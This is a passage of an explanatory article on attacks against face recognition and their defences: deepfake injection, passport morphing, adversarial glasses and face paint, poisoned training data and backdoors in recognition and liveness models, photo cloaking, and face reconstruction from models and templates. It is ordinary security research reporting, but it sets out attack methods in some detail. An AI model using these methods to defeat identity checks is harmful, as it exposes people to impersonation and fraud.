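A camera also marks its pictures unintentionally. Its pixels differ slightly in sensitivity, which adds a faint fixed pattern to every picture, known as photo-response non-uniformity. *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) used this pattern to test whether a video came from the customer's own camera. Deepfake videos passed a liveness check but failed the camera test. The liveness check was a simple program, written for the study, that looked for blinking and eye movement, so passing it proves little. Failing the camera test is more informative, although an attacker with enough pictures from the victim's phone might be able to copy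 the pattern.

Other methods look for signs of the virtual camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) covers both an impostor who sends ready-made video and one who films himself and swaps the face before the video reaches the system, because both rely on the same kind of software. Detecting a physical device such as Tsarfati's would require a different check.

Unpredictable challenges require actions that are difficult for deepfake software to render. A swapped face may flicker or break at the edges when the attacker turns his head sharply or puts a hand over his mouth. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this at Brno University of Technology with two freely available face-swap programs and a virtual camera. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks that imitated 24 other people. Each session began with two seconds of sitting still,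 then five to nine random actions. The deepfake detector had not been trained on output from either program.

Firc and colleagues measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine session, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The AUC was 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 while they performed the actions. Some of the improvement may have come from the active part giving the detector much more video to average over. The complete system missed 2 of 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). A bank could hardly reject one genuine customer in nine. With so few sessions, though, the true rates could easily be several points higher or lower.

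Turning or leaning the head gave the highest detection scores of any single kind of action against both programs, although with only six people the gain could be chance. Covering part of the face made detection worse against one program (an AUC of 0.840, compared with 0.910 for sitting still). That program had a feature that leaves hands in front of the face untouched, which probably removed the visible errors, but the researchers did not repeat the test with the feature off.

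Response time also helped to distinguish deepfakes from real faces. The median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions and 4.0 and 3.6 seconds with the two face-swap programs, because generating and transmitting the fake takes time. However, response time alone gave an AUC of only 0.732 per session, and faster hardware would shrink the difference. A deepfake can follow instructions, as Moore says, but challenges can still help if the system checks both that the movement happened and how the face looked during it.

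None of these defences replaces PAD. An authenticated camera signs whatever it records, including a mask, so a remote check has to verify both the scene and the source of the video.

### What the injection standards test

CEN/TS 18099, which European standards bodies approved in October 2024, gives laboratories a way to test injection defences. It separates the injection method (how false data gets into the system, such as through a virtual camera) from the injection instrument (the false picture or video, such as a deepfake). A product may defend against either or both. Testers also record how well the product accepts genuine users, and they rate each successful attack by the time, expertise, equipment and access it required.

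The specification excludes presentation attacks and the evaluation of cryptographic parts, such as the chip that holds a camera's signing key. A product that relies on signed pictures therefore needs a separate examination of its keys. In June 2026 the American laboratory iBeta began offering tests up to the specification's Level 3, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

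ISO is preparing an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, which it plans to publish in 2027. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* explains that ISO took up the project after a vote that closed in December 2024 and gave it to a joint group of biometrics and information security specialists. ISO lists it as a working draft whose comment period has closed. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) dates that stage to June 2025 in its entry, *ISO/IEC WD 25456*. Biometric Update reported in July 2026 that the standard was still in development and would probably grade attacks by difficulty.

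### Why one photograph can match two people

A morph is a blended photograph that lets two people share one passport. The attack doesn't require tampering with a camera or video stream at the border. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, credit *The Magic Passport*, a 2014 paper by Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, with the first academic description. At the gate, a live person stands in front of an authentic camera and the false image is the reference photograph, so neither presentation attack detection (PAD) nor injection detection has anything to detect.

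The geometry of templates explains why both faces can match. Let *a* and *b* be the two people's templates, each scaled to length 1, and let *s* be their cosine similarity. If the morph's template *m* lies exactly halfway between them, its similarity to each is

cos(*m*, *a*) = cos(*m*, *b*) = (1 + *s*) / √(2 + 2*s*) = √((1 + *s*) / 2)

The templates of two unrelated people have a similarity near 0, so they are almost at right angles. The morph's template is then about 45 degrees from each, which gives a similarity of about 0.71.

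A border gate compares the morph with a new picture of the traveller, which lowers the score. Suppose a new picture of either person typically scores 0.85 against that person's own template, and the difference has nothing to do with the other person's face. The morph then scores 0.85 × 0.71, or about 0.60, against the new picture, and at a threshold of 0.7 the gate rejects both people. If they resemble each other and *s* is 0.5, the score is 0.85 × 0.87, or about 0.74, and both pass. Real morphing software usually blends pictures rather than templates, so the result won't lie exactly halfway between the two templates, but the calculation shows why attackers choose a partner of the same sex and of similar age and appearance.

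In this example, a threshold above 0.74 would stop the morph, but it would also stop honest travellers whose passport photographs are old or poorly lit, because their scores vary around 0.85. Better recognition does not solve the problem. Busch points out that accurate algorithms' tolerance of changes in light and expression also helps them accept a morph. Figures that NIST's Mei Ngan presented in 2026 support him. Over seven years, leading developers' miss rates on ordinary photographs had fallen markedly, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

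NIST measures this vulnerability as the share of morphs that match both people when the threshold is set to a false match rate of one in 10,000. Morphs from recent generators score high on similar measures. *Arc2Morph* (2026) reports that 98.7% of its morphs on one set of photographs deceived all three commercial recognition systems tested, with a slightly lower rate on another set.

People are poor at spotting morphs too. According to Busch, even trained experts rarely detect more than 60% of them. He wrote in 2024 that European authorities knew of at least 1,000 cases from the previous five years. The true number is unknown because undetected morphs look like ordinary passport photographs.

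### Detecting a morph

Single-image detection examines only the suspect photograph, which may be all a passport office has. Blending can leave double edges around the iris or nostrils, uneven skin texture, or noise patterns from two different cameras. Retouching the picture, or printing and rescanning it, removes many of these traces.

Differential detection compares the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, such as a live picture from a border gate, and looks for features that belong to someone else. Two genuine photographs of the same traveller differ in lighting, age and expression, but a morph also partly resembles another person. NIST has added a test of "demorphing", in which an algorithm tries to recover the original faces from the blend.

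In August 2025 NIST summarised the accuracy of both methods at a false detection rate of 1%, or one false alarm per hundred genuine photographs. The best single-image detectors detected up to 100% of morphs if they had trained on examples from the same morphing software, but well below 40% when the software was unfamiliar. The best differential detectors detected between 72% and 90% across different kinds of software. In Ngan's figures from 2026, one leading differential detector detected about 72% at the same false detection rate. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, which ranks the algorithms, uses a stricter rate of 0.3%, so its miss rates are not directly comparable with these.

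Differential detection works better on unfamiliar morphs because it relies on identity rather than on the flaws left by a particular morphing program. However, if morphs are rare, most alarms from either method will be false, as with PAD, which limits how the methods can be used. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards. Ngan and Grother advise a passport office to set its threshold so that its staff can review each day's alarms. They also describe a trade-off at automated gates, where an operator who adds a morph detector may loosen the face matcher to keep queues short, which would let more ordinary impostors through.

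### Live enrolment

Morphing depends on the applicant supplying the photograph. If an official takes it in the passport office and sends it straight to the issuing system, the applicant never has a file or print to alter. NIST considers this more effective than trying to detect morphs later. In 2024, Busch named Norway, Sweden and Hungary among the few countries whose officials supervise the taking of the photograph.

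Live enrolment does not affect passports already in circulation, and a country that adopts it will still receive visitors whose governments have not. Border gates will therefore need morph detection for years. The authority must also control the camera that takes the photograph. If applicants can enrol from home on their own phones, they can use a virtual camera to send a morph in place of the live picture.

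## Adversarial images and tampered training

To make an adversarial image, an attacker uses a recognition model to calculate small changes to a picture, or a pattern to wear, that will change the template in the way they want. The image doesn't need to contain a second face, unlike a morph, which matches two people because it contains features of both. Tampering with training builds the error into the model itself, so that an ordinary face or a simple accessory can trigger it later.

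### The attack as a calculation

Let *x* be a picture, written as a list of pixel values, and let *f*(*x*) be the template that the model computes from it. The attacker adds a change *r* to the picture. To impersonate someone whose template is *t*, he solves

choose *r* to maximise cos(*f*(*x* + *r*), *t*), with |*rᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*

To evade recognition, he uses his own enrolled template *a* and reverses the aim:

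choose *r* to minimise cos(*f*(*x* + *r*), *a*), with the same limit

The cosine is the similarity score that the system compares with its threshold. The limit *ε* is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and people rarely notice a change of one or two units. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) gives another common version, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance and looks for the smallest change that produces it.

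An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the score. The fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest attacks, changes every value by *ε* in the direction that moves the score as the attacker wants. Later methods take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient at each one.

Such faint changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) summarised the explanation that each unit in a network adds up its inputs, so slight changes to all of them accumulate. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If a unit added them with equal weight, increasing every value by one would raise the sum by 150,528. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift it by about √150,528, or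 388. A real network is more complicated, but it responds to small changes much as a sum does.

The template doesn't have to move far. Suppose that it has only two numbers, with an enrolled template of (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.7, so the system accepts any template within about 45.6 degrees of the enrolled one. The customer's new picture has the template (0.85, 0.53), which is 31.8 degrees away and scores 0.85. If she alters the picture so that its template turns another 15 degrees away, the template becomes (0.68, 0.73). The score falls to 0.68 and the system no longer recognises her.

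A stranger who wants to pass as her usually has to turn his template further. It is likely to be almost at right angles to hers, at about (0, 1), so he has to turn it by more than 44 degrees. This is why evasion tends to be easier than impersonation. But a lookalike whose template is 50 degrees from hers scores 0.64 and would need to turn it by less than 5 degrees.

### Why attacks transfer between models

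An attacker seldom has a copy of the model that a bank or border gate uses. He can instead calculate the change on a model he does have, called a surrogate, and hope that it also deceives the target. This is called transfer. It occurs because models trained for the same task, often with similar designs and the same public collections of celebrity photographs, come to rely on some of the same features. A change that exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate will not transfer. According to Vakhshiteh and colleagues, changes transfer more easily between models with the same design but different training data than between models with different designs.

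Measured rates of transfer also depend on how closely the experiment copies a working system. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) tested attacks on four models, computing each attack without using the target model. Against a system that aligned faces before computing templates, a standard attack succeeded in 24.4% of cases. Including the alignment step in the attacker's calculation raised the rate to 74.6%. The success rate of a more elaborate attack rose from 86.0% to 98.2%, and about half of that gain came from making the change to the image tolerate different picture sizes. A model can therefore look robust in a test only because the attack was prepared for the wrong input.

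### Printed eyeglass frames

A change that works in a digital file may fail in front of a camera. Sharif and colleagues altered whole faces digitally and found that an average change of 1.7 units per pixel was enough to fool the recognition system. Printing and scanning such changes introduced an average error of 22.9 units, more than thirteen times the change itself. Pose and light add further errors, because a turned head moves the pattern across the picture and a shadow alters its colours.

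The researchers therefore confined the pattern to the front of a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture. Within that area the colours could change as much as necessary, since people expect glasses to have a colour. The calculation also had to produce one pattern that would work in many photographs of the wearer:

choose *r* to minimise Σ *L*(*x* + *r*, *t*) + *κ*₁ · TV(*r*) + *κ*₂ · NPS(*r*)

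The loss *L* is low when the network gives the target's name *t*, and the sum runs over a set of photographs *x* of the wearer. TV, or total variation, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras record poorly. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The constants *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ weight the two penalties. The researchers also shifted and rotated the frames slightly during the calculation, so the pattern would still work if the glasses moved on the wearer's nose.

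Three of the researchers wore the printed frames. They had full knowledge of the two networks they attacked, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The table gives the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded. The last column counts only successes in which the network's confidence in its answer also passed a threshold.

| Network | Wearer | Evasion | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
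|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Evasion worked for all three wearers, although wearer C needed larger frames against the smaller network. He was the only person in its training pictures who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. Success at impersonation depended heavily on the wearer and the randomly chosen target, and two of the six attempts never succeeded when the match had to meet a threshold.

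These were easy conditions for an attacker. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, with neutral expressions, in a room without outside windows. The networks assigned each face a name from a short list instead of comparing templates at a strict false match rate. Even with its threshold, the larger network had a false acceptance rate of 0.4%, 4,000 times the one-in-a-million rate common in high-security verification. The experiment had no live-face check, so it tested only the recognition model and does not show whether the wearer would have got through a complete login.

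### Painted faces and other physical attacks

Glasses computed for one wearer and one model are of limited use to anyone else. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern that anyone could paint on their face to evade recognition, without knowing anything about the model. They limited the search to stripes and chevrons (V-shaped bands) and varied only the width, angle and colours. Painting a pattern on a face took five to ten minutes.

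The team at the University of Luxembourg tested ten openly available models. They used an image generator, GPT-5.2, to add the patterns to existing photographs. They also painted three of the patterns on 20 volunteers and photographed them in five poses at two distances, which gave 1,120 photographs, including those of unpainted faces. The table shows how accurately some of the models recognised people with the most effective pattern.

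| Model | Real faces, no paint | Real faces, random pattern | Computed pattern, generated pictures | Computed pattern, real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet (trained on CASIA-WebFace) | 98.6% | 90.0% | 3.5% | 55.3% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 26.2% | 80.2% |

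The computed pattern impaired recognition much more than a random one, so covering skin with paint does not explain the whole effect. But the pattern was far weaker on real faces than in the simulation, which predicted a near-total failure for IResNet100. The actual loss was 5 percentage points. The difference is partly due to the photographs. The volunteers' pictures were sharp and evenly lit, and the team took each person's pictures on a single day, which makes recognition easier than with the press photographs used in the simulation.

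Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers, a newer kind of network that includes TransFace, resist the patterns better than the older convolutional kind. They also write that larger IResNet models, which are convolutional, resisted them well. But size does not explain the results, since the smallest of the three IResNet models, IResNet18, scored 97.2% with the pattern, while the middle one fell to 80.1%.

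The models received photographs directly, without a live-face check. Several volunteers said Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint, and the researchers suggest Face ID's threshold may be very strict. They give no count of these failures, and the phone's live-face check could also have caused them. In the main experiment, the researchers tuned the thresholds to the volunteers. A police search of a very large gallery would need a higher threshold, which would make the paint more effective.

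Other recent attacks use equipment instead of paint. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) presents patterns that a person displays on a phone screen to evade recognition, and reports that patterns computed on surrogate models worked against a commercial camera. According to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, a 2025 method called ProjAttacker uses a projector to cast a pattern onto the face and requires controlled light. They also say that AT3D, a printed three-dimensional piece worn on the face, can evade both recognition and anti-spoofing checks. It has to fit the wearer precisely. An attacker must pass both kinds of check to be accepted at a bank login, so AT3D is more relevant to that threat than the glasses or the paint.

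### Defences against an attacker who adapts

The most popular defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway:

choose *θ* to minimise Σ max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *r*, *y*), where the maximum is over all *r* within the limit *ε*

Here *θ* stands for the model's internal parameters, and *L* is its loss on a picture *x* of person *y*. The inner step finds the most damaging change, and the outer step adjusts the model to resist it. The additional attacks slow training, and adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, warn that the model remains vulnerable to other kinds of attack. For example, a model trained to ignore faint noise across the whole picture may still fail against an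 attack that uses brightly coloured glasses.

Input checks examine or clean the picture before the model processes it, without changing the model. One approach is to train a separate detector to recognise adversarial images. Another is to blur, compress or otherwise transform every picture to try to destroy the adversarial pattern. A third, purification, tries to remove the adversarial change itself. Kilany and Mahfouz note that it is better to purify only suspicious pictures, because cleaning genuine ones can cause the system to reject honest users.

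All these checks are weaker against an attacker who knows about them. Such an attacker can add a detector's score to the attack's objective and look for a change that deceives both the detector and the recognition model. If the system transforms the picture, the attacker can include the transformation in the calculation, as *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* did with alignment. The checks still make the attack harder, but testing them only against old attacks overstates how much harder.

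The attacker also has the advantage of moving second. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) point out that in evasion the defender must commit to a defence, which the attacker can then study and respond to. The developer can retrain later, but the attacker can then respond again.

Query monitoring looks for users who submit many similar pictures to learn from the answers. Sharif and colleagues tested how many queries an attacker would need against Face++, a commercial service that returned the three most likely names with confidence scores. They altered digital pictures of glasses and succeeded in all twelve runs, which covered four pairs of people. The average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134, depending on the pair, and the service allowed 50,000 free queries a month. Only ten people were enrolled, which made the task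 easier than it would be with a large gallery. However, attacks that build a face from returned scores have since needed as few as 100 queries against much stronger models.

A service can set a much lower limit on queries, look for series of nearly identical pictures and stop returning scores. An attacker can respond by spreading queries over many accounts. Monitoring also cannot detect the preparation of a transfer attack, because the attacker does this on his own computer and may submit only the final picture.

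How well supervision works depends less on the details of the pattern. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) observe in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* that many physical attacks look odd, and a border officer can ask a traveller to take off his glasses. Remote logins and street cameras have no officer to ask people to remove their glasses or wash their faces.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data. A backdoor is a hidden fault in the model that produces a particular error under particular conditions. Poisoned data can create a backdoor, but so can a direct change to the finished model. Poisoning may also do no more than make the model recognise certain people badly. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) classes such attacks as "training-only", because the attacker does not need to alter any picture after the model goes into use.

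In the classic backdoor attack, an attacker adds pictures of various people wearing the same distinctive glasses to the training data and labels them all with the target's name. The network learns to associate the glasses with the target, so it identifies anyone wearing them as the target but otherwise recognises people normally. *FoggySight* (2020) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a small number of altered training photographs was enough to create the backdoor and a real pair of glasses served as the trigger.

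Such glasses need no computed pattern, unlike the frames that Sharif's team printed. Those frames exploited errors that a model makes even when nobody has tampered with its training, whereas here the attacker has trained the model to make a new one. The trigger can also be much less obvious than glasses. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes MakeupAttack, which applies subtle make-up to the attacker's training pictures and labels them as the target.

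Large training sets come from the web and contain millions of pictures, too many for anyone to inspect. Yet a poisoned label does not automatically give an attacker access to a working system. Zehavi and colleagues note that most published attacks target models that choose from a fixed list of people in the training data. A bank's model instead compares templates of customers who were not in its training data, so a trigger tied to a name in that data may have no effect on them.

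### Changing the finished model

Zehavi and colleagues, of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, avoided this difficulty by changing how a model arranges templates. They edited only the model's last layer, without further training. In their scenario, an attacker downloads a free public model, edits it and uploads it as an improved version. Developers often retrain the last layer for legitimate reasons, so a difference there would not look suspicious.

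The method works because all of one person's templates point in nearly the same direction. If the model discards that direction, only the small differences between the person's pictures remain. Suppose two pictures of one woman have the templates (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0, 0.995), which score 0.98. Without the third number, they become (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0). These point in opposite directions and score −1, so the system treats the pictures as showing two different people.

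The same operation can make two people look like one person. If their templates are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), they score 0. When the model discards the direction in which they differ, both templates become (0.5, 0.5, 0) and score 1. The model in the experiment had 512 dimensions, so removing one had little effect on everyone else.

The researchers tested the method, which doesn't require anyone to wear anything or alter a picture, on an open-source version of FaceNet. When they hid ten celebrities one at a time, the altered model classified two pictures of the hidden person as different people in 97.0% to 98.3% of comparisons. With all ten hidden in the same model, the lowest rate was 96.4%, and accuracy on other people fell only from 99.35% to 98.87%. They also merged the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, after which pictures of one matched pictures of the other in 98.5% of comparisons.

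Merging was less reliable for randomly chosen pairs. It succeeded in 94.8% of comparisons on the standard test, but in 77.5% on a harder test that required a stricter threshold, and in 67.5% with another version of the model. Hiding people became slightly easier at the stricter setting. Stricter thresholds usually make impersonation harder and evasion easier, so merging would probably succeed less often at the strict thresholds that banks and border gates use. The researchers did not test those thresholds.

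Developers may have honest reasons to make a similar change. For example, data-protection law may come to require a working system to forget someone, a possibility considered in *Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026). Deleting that person's pictures and retraining does not achieve this, because a good model also recognises people who were not in its training data. The team instead retrained models to scatter the chosen people's templates, which made those people nearly unidentifiable while the models continued to recognise others. An inspector may find it hard to tell a lawful removal from a criminal's attempt to hide, unless the developer has kept a record of who requested the change.

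### A backdoor in the live-face check

Attackers can also target the part of the system that detects fakes. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tried to make two detectors, STDN and PatchNet, accept one particular fake, a face displayed on a screen. They embedded features of that fake in pictures of genuine faces from the training data. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals and kept their correct label, "live", so the detector would learn to associate those features with live faces.

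The table gives the main results on two public datasets, SiW and OULU-NPU. The error rate is the average of the detector's miss rate for attacks (APCER) and its false alarm rate for genuine users (BPCER).

| Collection and detector | Genuine pictures replaced | Chosen fake accepted | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, STDN | 50% | 100% | 12.68% | 19.06% |
| SiW, PatchNet | 60% | 100% | 2.56% | 1.98% |
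| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80% | 43.33% | 8.37% | 8.00% |

The attack could succeed completely, but only after the researchers had replaced at least half of the genuine pictures. On the OULU-NPU dataset, even replacing 80% got the fake accepted less than half the time. A dishonest supplier or employee might be able to replace that many pictures, but an outsider who slips a few files into a public collection would not.

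In Iwamatsu and colleagues' figures, STDN's overall error rose by more than six percentage points, or about half, when the attack's success rate reached 100%. They write that the error showed almost no change, which would make the attack hard to notice, but a developer who had also trained the detector on clean data would probably notice the increase. Their claim fits PatchNet better, since its error rate fell slightly. Each backdoor was built around one chosen fake, so the results do not mean that the detectors would accept other people's photographs or masks.

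### The limits of detecting tampering

An ordinary accuracy test usually misses a backdoor because the model behaves normally for almost everyone. Inspectors can instead look for training pictures whose templates lie far from others with the same label. This method, spectral signature analysis, has difficulty with subtle triggers, according to *From Detection to Correction*. The usual repairs include retraining the model or removing suspect units from it. These repairs start only after someone has found a problem and require a lot of computing when the model is large.

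Another approach is to search a finished model for its trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a search for wearable triggers, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. In an experiment where the network did have a trigger, the method's five best guesses included the correct one in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for simply trying the possibilities.

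Searching for a trigger cannot find the backdoors that Zehavi's team created, because the trigger is a person's natural face. However, their edit makes the model discard a direction, so the matrix in its last layer no longer has full rank and the templates it produces cannot vary in every dimension. Zehavi and colleagues propose checking the matrix's rank, but they also show that an attacker can restore full rank without losing the backdoor, so the check would catch only attackers who had not done this.

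An operator can test directly for the consequences of tampering, at least for people it already knows about. If the police hold several photographs of each person on a watch-list, they can check that each person's photographs still match one another. A model that hides one of these people would clearly fail. The test can't reveal a hidden person who is not on the list, or a traveller whom the model confuses with an accomplice the police have never photographed. Öztürk and colleagues add that a backdoor might work only when the system combines several pictures of a person, in which case tests with single pictures would miss it. An operator can avoid some of these problems by obtaining the model from its original publisher and confirming that the file has not changed since, but this relies on the publisher's honesty.

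### Photo cloaking

Some people use poisoning to protect themselves from face search services, which companies build with photographs collected from social media. Cloaking tools let users make adversarial changes to their pictures before posting them. The changes are nearly invisible, but they move the picture's template away from the user's true one. If a company enrols the cloaked pictures under the user's name, a later, unaltered photograph of the user should not match them.

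Fawkes, released in July 2020, had more than 500,000 downloads by the following April. LowKey appeared in January 2021. Early tests of this kind of protection looked promising. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports a related method that cut a model's accuracy on protected people to 8%, half of what it was with an earlier method. That result applies only if a company trains on the altered pictures once and does nothing to counter them.

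Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that a company can apply newer recognition models to cloaked pictures it has already copied. Suppose a woman cloaks her photographs in 2020 and a company copies them. A year later, the company adopts a better model and recomputes the templates from its stored copies. The cloak was designed to work against the models of 2020 and may have no effect on the new one. She can use a better cloaking tool on her next photograph, but she can't change the copies the company already has. Her face will change only slowly, so those copies remain useful for years.

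An attacker trying to evade recognition has the advantage of acting second, since he can adapt his patterned glasses to the system in front of him. A person who cloaks a photograph has to act first, so her cloak must work against every later model, while the company needs only one model that resists it. The researchers also do not expect an arms race in which better cloaks restore the protection, because once a company has a model that defeats the old cloaks, it can ignore newer photographs and rely on those it collected earlier.

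The researchers tested the argument on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people in turn, they cloaked all the pictures of that person that the company would collect, then tried to recognise the person in other, unaltered pictures. Fawkes failed against MagFace, a model published eight months after Fawkes. LowKey failed against a face recognition model that the researchers made from CLIP, a general image model released in the same month as LowKey. The company in this scenario only has to replace its model and doesn't need to know about cloaking.

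A company that does not want to wait for a better model can train its own on cloaked pictures, because the cloaking tools are public. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran Fawkes and LowKey on pictures of half the celebrities and trained a model to recognise each person with and without a cloak. The model then recognised cloaked people who had not been part of that training. Another model detected cloaked pictures almost perfectly. A tool that made secret, random choices for each user might stop companies from preparing this way, but nobody had designed one that worked, and a company could still wait for a better model.

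The experiments cover only these two tools, so the broader claim that no form of poisoning can protect users depends on the argument, which assumes that companies keep old photographs, know whose they are and continue to get better models. Those assumptions are reasonable for a face search company, but a cloak that works for a year could still help someone who needs to avoid recognition only for that year, provided that the company has no uncloaked pictures of her. She cannot check whether the cloak works, because she cannot see which model the company uses. Radiya-Dixit's team worry most about people who would have posted nothing but publish their photographs because they trust the cloak.

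## Reconstructing faces from models, templates and scores

A recognition system's model, its stored templates and the scores it returns all contain information about people's faces. Four kinds of attack extract some of it, and they differ in what the attacker starts with and what he learns.

| Attack | What the attacker has | What he learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | A trained model, or the ability to query it, and the name of someone it can recognise | Roughly what that person looked like in the training photographs |
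| Membership inference | A model, or the ability to query it, and usually some photographs of a person | Whether that person's photographs were in the training set |
| Template inversion | A person's template and access to the model that computed it | A face image that matches the template |
| Reconstruction from scores | The ability to compare pictures of his choice with an enrolled person and see the scores | An estimate of the hidden template, and from it a face image that matches |

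Model inversion and membership inference expose people in the model's training data, often celebrities whose pictures a developer copied from the web. People enrolled in a working system, such as a bank's customers, are usually not in that data, but template inversion and reconstruction from scores expose them.

### Model inversion

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, rebuilt faces from models that choose a name from a fixed list. Their attacker has the model and knows one of the names, but has no photograph of that person. If *f*(*x*) is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that picture *x* shows the named person, he solves

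choose *x* to minimise 1 − *f*(*x*)

The attacker starts with a blank picture, uses the gradient to change every pixel in the direction that raises the model's confidence in the target's name, and repeats this until the confidence stops rising. An adversarial attack uses a similar calculation but keeps the picture close to an existing photograph. Here the picture can change without limit, so it comes to resemble whatever the model has learned to associate with the name.

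The researchers trained three networks on black-and-white photographs of 40 people and rebuilt a face for each name. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to match each rebuilt face to one of five photographs or answer that the person was not among them. For the simplest network, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and up to 87% when the person was in one of the photographs. Random guessing among the six answers would be right about 17% of the time. Workers who had done well on at least five of the tasks reached almost 95%.

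The attack recovered less from the more accurate networks. The simplest had an error rate of 7.5% and the deepest 3.3%, but faces rebuilt from the deepest were much blurrier. The simplest network has a single layer, which scores each name by a weighted sum of the pixels. The weights for a name therefore already form a crude portrait, which probably explains why this network was so easy to invert.

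An attacker who can only query a model has to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time. Fredrikson and colleagues used pictures with 10,304 pixels. Each pixel needed about two queries, so a single step took more than 20,000 queries, or about 24 minutes at 70 milliseconds per query. The attack on the simplest of their three networks finished in about a minute, because it needed only a few steps and its queries ran much faster. The other two networks needed thousands of steps, and the researchers estimated that rebuilding one face would take 50 to 80 days.

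*The Secret Revealer* reported that attempts to invert even simple neural networks had failed to produce convincing pictures, and that the only successes so far were on simpler models such as logistic regression. The good results on the single-layer network of 2015 fit this assessment, because that network is a form of logistic regression. Deep networks are harder to invert because they also give high confidence to many meaningless patterns. The paper's generative attack avoids these patterns by training an image generator on public photographs of other people, then searching only among the realistic faces it can produce.

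A model learns to recognize each person from many photographs, so there is no single original to recover. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* accounts for this by recovering a range of possible faces for each person. The image generator also adds plausible detail where the model learned none, so a sharp picture may be inaccurate.

All these model inversion attacks start from a name that the model can return. A bank's model returns templates instead, so the attacks would not reveal its customers' faces.

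### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a person's photographs were used to train a model, without reconstructing her face. This may help someone who suspects that a company used her photographs without permission. It could also harm her by revealing that she was in a sensitive training set, such as a collection of police photographs.

The attack works because models tend to respond differently to data they were trained on than to new data. A model that names people may be more confident about pictures from its training set. A model that computes templates may produce more similar templates for a person's pictures if it was trained on that person. The attacker measures this confidence or similarity and compares it with a cut-off, which he sets using people he knows were or were not in the training set.

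This test can give a misleading result if the photographs are too alike. If a woman checks five pictures taken on the same afternoon, their templates will be very similar even if the model wasn't trained on pictures of her, because her hair, her age and the lighting are the same in all of them. A fair test needs comparison pictures of people outside the training set, with each person's pictures as alike as hers.

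Fredrikson and colleagues suggested that a very accurate model inversion might reveal whether a person was in the training set, but they did not test this on faces. They did find a related effect when they used models trained on lifestyle surveys to guess respondents' answers to sensitive questions. Precision (the share of positive guesses that were right) was up to 70 percentage points higher for people in the training data than for others. These models were decision trees, which work very differently from face recognition networks, so one can infer little about faces from the size of this effect.

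### Template inversion

Storing templates instead of photographs is partly a privacy measure. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) reports that Chinese rules in force since June 2025 forbid organisations to store raw face images unless the law requires it or the person separately consents. The rules direct organisations to use identifying features instead. Template inversion weakens this protection because it turns the features back into a face.

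The attacker collects public photographs, has the recognition model compute a template for each, and trains a second network, the inverter, to go from template to picture. Let *E* be the recognition model, *G* the inverter and *t* = *E*(*x*) the template of photograph *x*. In simplified form, he adjusts the inverter to

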